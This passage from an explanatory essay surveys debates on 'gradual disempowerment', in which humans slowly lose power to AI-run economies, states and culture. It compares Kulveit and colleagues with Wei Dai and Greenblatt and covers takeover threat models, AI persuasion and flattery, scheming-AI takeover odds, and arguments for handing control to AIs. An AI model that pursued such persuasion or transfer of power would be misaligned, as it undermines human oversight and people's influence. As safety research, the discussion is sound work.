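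Trouble in one system then spreads to the others. People who are losing their jobs might ask the state to protect them, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend. Eventually, people might be unable to influence anything important, or even to secure what they need to live.

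One reader objected that bureaucracies and corporations were taking power from ordinary people long before AI. The authors replied that such organisations have so far relied on humans, so they could do only what humans thought of and were willing to carry out. AI removes that limit, but perhaps not completely. A company that still needs a few hundred specialists has to keep them happy, which may do little for anyone else. The argument is therefore more convincing about most people losing power than about everyone losing it.

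### Culture without human carriers

Culture is the part of the argument closest to Dai's worry, because it concerns what people believe and value. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves as people vary old ideas, pass some on and drop the rest. Until recently, every step happened in human minds. Many ideas have harmed the people who held them, but ideas that did too much harm left too few people to pass them on.

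AI can take part in each step. One system can write an article, another can recommend it, and a third can discuss it with a lonely reader who used to discuss such things with friends. None of these systems is harmed if the article's idea is bad for people.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 people follow a diet that makes many of them ill. Each year the group gains new followers equal to 10% of its size and loses 15% who give up or die. It shrinks by 5% a year, and about 360 people are left after 20 years. Now suppose AI systems also promote the diet, because articles about it hold readers' attention, and bring in another 20% a year. The group then grows by 15% a year and has more than 16,000 members after 20 years, even though the diet is no healthier.

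Those followers have a false belief about food, but their values may be sound. A belief that resisting automation is selfish would be closer to value corruption. Companies whose managers hold it will probably automate faster. If automation makes those companies richer, they can pay for more of the films, advertisements and research that everyone else sees. One of the paper's authors expected ideologies that favour handing power to AI to spread in much this way, and thought this had already begun.

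People's values could change in this way without anyone intending it. In Dai's accidental routes, an AI goes wrong while helping a particular person, for example by finding an argument that person cannot resist. In the cultural case, each AI might give its user honest help, and the damage would come from which ideas spread, so a company could check every conversation for flattery and manipulation and find nothing wrong.

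The weakest point is the assumption that AI-driven culture will favour ideas that take power away from people. A commenter accepted that AI would tailor media more closely to each person, but saw no reason why competition for attention should favour such ideas. The commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. This objection works well against any scenario in which people lose sight of plain facts, because hunger is hard to hide. It works less well for questions such as whether a life spent mostly with AI companions is a good one, which well-fed people could still get wrong. The experiments on persuasion and flattery followed individual users, so they provide little evidence about either kind of mistake.

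### Failing judgement and changed incentives

The problems Dai describes are failures of a person's judgement. An AI could talk a retired teacher into a moral view she would once have found appalling, even if she is financially independent. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, can happen to people with excellent judgement. Every manager in an industry might see that replacing all its workers with AI will end badly, but still replace their own because their competitors will.

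Human safety problems and gradual disempowerment often occur together, since people run institutions and may be careless or self-serving when they do. The post on the ten ways compares AI to a button that pays you $1 million each time you press it but has a 1% chance of destroying the world. If 100 people press it once each, the world has about a 37% chance of surviving. A commenter wrote that he tended to call such things human safety problems, where the post used the term gradual disempowerment. He was probably Dai, since both the vocabulary and the proposals in the comment are Dai's. If AIs were pressing the buttons, he added, "we'd call that a 'safety problem' and try to take away their power!"

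He thought the wording mattered because it suggests different remedies. People worried about disempowerment try to keep humans in charge, while those worried about human safety problems try to find out why humans are unsafe and make them safer. In the same thread, another reader wanted to spread the power that comes from AI as widely as possible, so that people could keep one another sane and in check. The first commenter doubted that this could last, because someone who owned a tiny part of the solar system could create AIs or simulated people there and rule them completely. He proposed a long pause in AI development, to give people time to solve metaphilosophy and make enough moral progress to want to fix the problem, but admitted that this was a long shot.

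On either view, AI that does what its principal wants may not be enough. Dai argues that the principal may want the wrong thing, and Kulveit and colleagues add that the principal may be an institution. Companies and governments build and deploy most AI. If that AI faithfully serves an institution that no longer needs people, it will serve people less and less.

The two problems differ more in whether anyone would notice them. A person with a human safety problem may be unable to see it, because they would have to check with the same judgement that has failed. The signs of gradual disempowerment, such as falling wages and useless strikes, are much easier to see. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could respond to the problems as they emerge, which may be impossible with an AI takeover or a coup. That seems to be an advantage of slow change, but its value depends on when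 people respond. In the strike example, workers have much more bargaining power if they act while they can still stop half of production than if they wait until they can stop only 5%. They may not want to act at all if the culture has meanwhile taught them to welcome what is happening.

### Whether aligned advisers would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the main objection in the LessWrong discussion. He considered a future in which researchers have solved *single-single alignment*, meaning that each AI does what one designer or user intends, at little extra cost. He argued that people would then ask their AIs what would happen under various ways of running a company or a country, and would reject any that would leave humans with no power. They would not need to be noble or to cooperate, because shareholders, board members and officials would want to keep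 their own power. Greenblatt did worry about a few people using AI to seize power from everyone else, but he thought that was a different danger that most of the paper's remedies would not help with.

The writer who listed the ten ways replied that asking for advice takes time. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that lets humans deliberate for days or weeks will lose to one that does not. He proposed a simple model with two teams of humans and AIs, in which the team with more power at the end of a week survives. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in team B say the same but add that they must stay in charge. He predicted that team A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

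Greenblatt answered that with aligned AI, B's extra condition puts it at almost no disadvantage. Its AI can seek power just as A's does while leaving the humans to decide what to do with the resources in the long run, so B has nearly an even chance. He also worked out B's chances if alignment is still unsolved. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and then spends one month on safety work that has a 50% chance of succeeding. B stays in front only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, so its chance of winning with an aligned AI is 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6. That is a third of an even chance. But in his view this would be an ordinary failure to align AI, and the work of preventing it would set B back only once.

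Much depends on whether keeping humans in charge weakens a team once or every year. A single 10% loss leaves the team slightly weaker permanently. If the team loses 10% every year relative to its rivals, it has about 12% of its original relative strength after 20 years. Greenblatt's view seems more likely if humans only set the final goals, and his opponent's seems more likely if humans have to understand and approve each important decision.

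Another reply was that advice cannot solve a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each gains by not doing so. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said their claim was that even fully aligned personal AIs would not necessarily solve such problems in people's favour. He was not certain of this, and wrote in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that for him the question was whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. His example was a group of small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, but they might instead race to make threats they could not take back, or the less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated agreement for fear that it would eventually leave their states powerless.

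Others questioned who would be asking for advice, and what they would be asking. One of the authors argued that prime ministers and chief executives already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them. He imagined asking a wise AI whether people were on the way to disempowerment. In his scenario, the AI politely says yes and adds that they need to reform the government on a massive scale, but explains that it can't advise on this because many government-aligned systems are watching it. It also offers some mental health tips.

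### Wisdom as a missing ingredient

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, connected this argument with the one Dai had been making since 2018, though without using Dai's term. He described an optimistic view in which people do not want bad things to happen, so they will ask their AI how to prevent them and follow its advice. He also described a pessimistic view based on what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not produce wisdom from nothing. If someone would rather keep a cherished belief than avoid a disaster, an AI can do as they wish and leave them miserable or dead.

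Developers could build an AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes pointed out that the wisdom would then come from the developers, and that people who are not yet wise would decide whether to build or use such an AI. The AI would also change people by design, so they would no longer be fully in control, and the developers would have to get it right the first time. He ended undecided between the two views.

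A commenter suggested that it might be enough for some people to take good advice. If only 1% did, humans might lose 99% of their influence over the distant future, but that loss would happen only once and they would keep the rest. Byrnes replied that solving many problems requires nearly everyone to be wise. For example, if half of US officials early in a pandemic asked their AIs how to avoid outlawing tests for the disease, and the other half asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, testing might still end up outlawed. His reply works for decisions that a minority can block, such as a treaty to end a race, but the commenter's suggestion works better for money, which a prudent minority can keep.

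Kulveit added that he had similar thoughts before writing about what he calls the self-unalignment problem, the conflict among a single person's values. He thought that putting these conflicting values into a process like Christiano's iterated amplification could produce almost anything, including something very bad. He had discussed this with Christiano years earlier and believed it was one of their main disagreements. But he also noticed that existing AIs already extrapolate people's values a good deal, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

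Greenblatt's objection is compatible with much of Dai's argument. Greenblatt wrote that even if researchers solve alignment, people might use vast resources badly because they do not think carefully, or might "go crazy" under the influence of persuasion or other cultural forces. He did not think either would leave humans without power. Dai would probably agree, since he fears what people with power might do.

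After a long exchange, one participant summed up Greenblatt's position as most humans losing control while some keep it. Greenblatt had already said he did not expect the typical person to find this reassuring. The participant still found the prospect alarming, because one to three people might end up in charge, perhaps forever, and power might corrupt them. They put the chance of either gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power at about 40%, and the chance of direct takeover by a scheming AI at about 10%. The 40% figure combines two outcomes that Greenblatt wanted to keep separate, so it does not show how likely either one is.

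### Shell games

Kulveit's fullest answer to critics is *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), which describes two habits he kept meeting when discussing the paper. One is named after the shell game, a trick in which a conjuror moves a pea between cups so that it is never where you look. Kulveit thought experts similarly moved the problem of keeping people in power from their own field to another. An economist expects the state to regulate companies, someone who studies the state expects culture to restrain it, and someone who studies culture might point to economic power. Each can be right about how these systems work today, but all three restraints rely on institutions needing people, so they may weaken at the same time.

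Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one cause makes them all fail together, it is 20%. A critic who treats each system as a backup for the others is in effect assuming independence. Kulveit gives good reasons to doubt that assumption, but the failures need not all happen together either. For example, a country might tax AI companies heavily and pay everyone a generous income long after most jobs have gone.

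The other habit is a flinch, in which someone follows the argument up to a point and then turns away from it. Kulveit's description may be accurate, but it is hard to use as evidence, because people also turn away from arguments they think are wrong, and an outsider often cannot tell which has happened. The commenter who asked about the gold statues offered a fairer test. He wanted a simple story, plausible at each step, that ended with AIs in power rather than a few rich shareholders or a dictator. In the same thread, one of the authors sketched a scenario in which a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI, rival factions compete to edit its instructions, and the muddled result serves the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised. Greenblatt agreed that an AI with such a badly chosen goal could be catastrophic. In that scenario, however, somebody has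 given the AI the wrong goal, which is close to misalignment in the usual sense.

### Whether losing power would be bad

Other critics accept that people may lose power but doubt that this would be a disaster. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that aligned AI could be better in all these respects, and that refusing to hand over control might therefore be a grave mistake. Dai made a similar suggestion in 2018, that power be transferred to safer AIs. In both cases, somebody has to judge when the AIs are good enough.

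When Kulveit (2025) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He wrote that groups often decline in relative power as economies grow, and that few people now regret that the industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy. Duvenaud has used the same history as a warning, noting that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of them missed out on the new wealth.

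This matters for the common suggestion that people could live on shares in AI companies. Suppose you own 1% of an economy worth 100, and a new industry in which you own nothing grows until the whole economy is worth 10,000. Your property is still worth 1, but your share has fallen to 0.01%. You would be as rich as before, and perhaps better off if the new industry made everything cheaper, but you would have far less influence. A fund that bought shares in every new company would prevent this, provided those companies sold shares to the public and the law continued to protect small owners.

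By August 2026 critics were also questioning the timetable. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) examines the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It finds that such accounts assume, explicitly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is reasonable to question, because mass unemployment could lead to unrest, new governments or a collapse in demand, any of which might slow AI down. But competition between countries could keep AI development going through a crisis, as it has kept weapons programmes going.

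### Where the idea came from

Dai described harm from faithful AI more than six years before Kulveit and colleagues did, on a forum that several of them used. Yet neither he nor human safety problems appear in the paper's text, references or acknowledgements. The list of ten ways does not mention him either. Its author says that one of the concerns behind the idea, the way organisations use measurements to control people, was important to him before he learned about deep learning in 2012, which was well before Dai's posts.

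Two of the authors might have come across Dai's argument early. Krueger co-wrote the 2018 paper on reward modelling that prompted Dai to ask DeepMind about unsafe users, but nothing shows that he followed Dai's exchange with Leike. Kulveit published the essay "Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment" in the same month as Dai's two main posts. It treats a human mind as many interacting parts, which makes it unclear what an AI should align itself with. This overlaps with Dai's doubts about human values, but the essay starts from a theory of how the brain makes predictions rather than from a list of machine failures.

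Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) has a stronger claim. In its first scenario, people use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure, such as reported satisfaction in place of good lives, and slowly lose the ability to steer society. In its second, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy, and people may suddenly lose control during a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues cite this essay, although a LessWrong commenter complained that they misdescribed it as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. Some of Dai's concern could have reached them through Christiano, who told Dai in late 2018 that AI might be better at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it. But Christiano raised that point himself, so the exchange does not show that he got it from Dai.

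Andrew Critch and Krueger had also worked on failures among many agents. Their 2020 research agenda, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", sorts problems by whether one person or many delegate work to one AI or many. The simplest case, with one person and one AI, is "single-single alignment". In 2021 Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and gradually use up things humans need, such as farmland and drinking water. He called the pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that continues even if you replace any particular company or machine in it. Christiano objected that if every firm's AI really served the firm's shareholders, the firms would see the danger and coordinate to avoid it. Greenblatt cited this dispute when he objected to *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025.

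| Earlier work | Evidence of a link to *Gradual Disempowerment* | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, "What failure looks like" (2019) | The paper cites it | Documented |
| Critch and Krueger's research agenda (2020) | Krueger co-wrote both | Plausible, through a shared author |
| Critch on the production web (2021) | Very similar argument by Krueger's earlier co-author | Plausible |
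| Kulveit's essay on the mind (2018) | Same author, with a related concern about what AI should serve | Plausible |
| Dai's posts on human safety problems (2018) | No citation or acknowledgement; two possible points of contact | Only a resemblance |

The two lines of work have since come closer together. Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote the 2026 study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, which looks at individual users and so deals with Dai's subject more directly than their earlier paper did. Dai has listed concentration of power alongside AI persuasion among the "non-takeover AI risks". He thinks the economics of advanced AI may favour it so strongly that no good solution to concentration of power exists.
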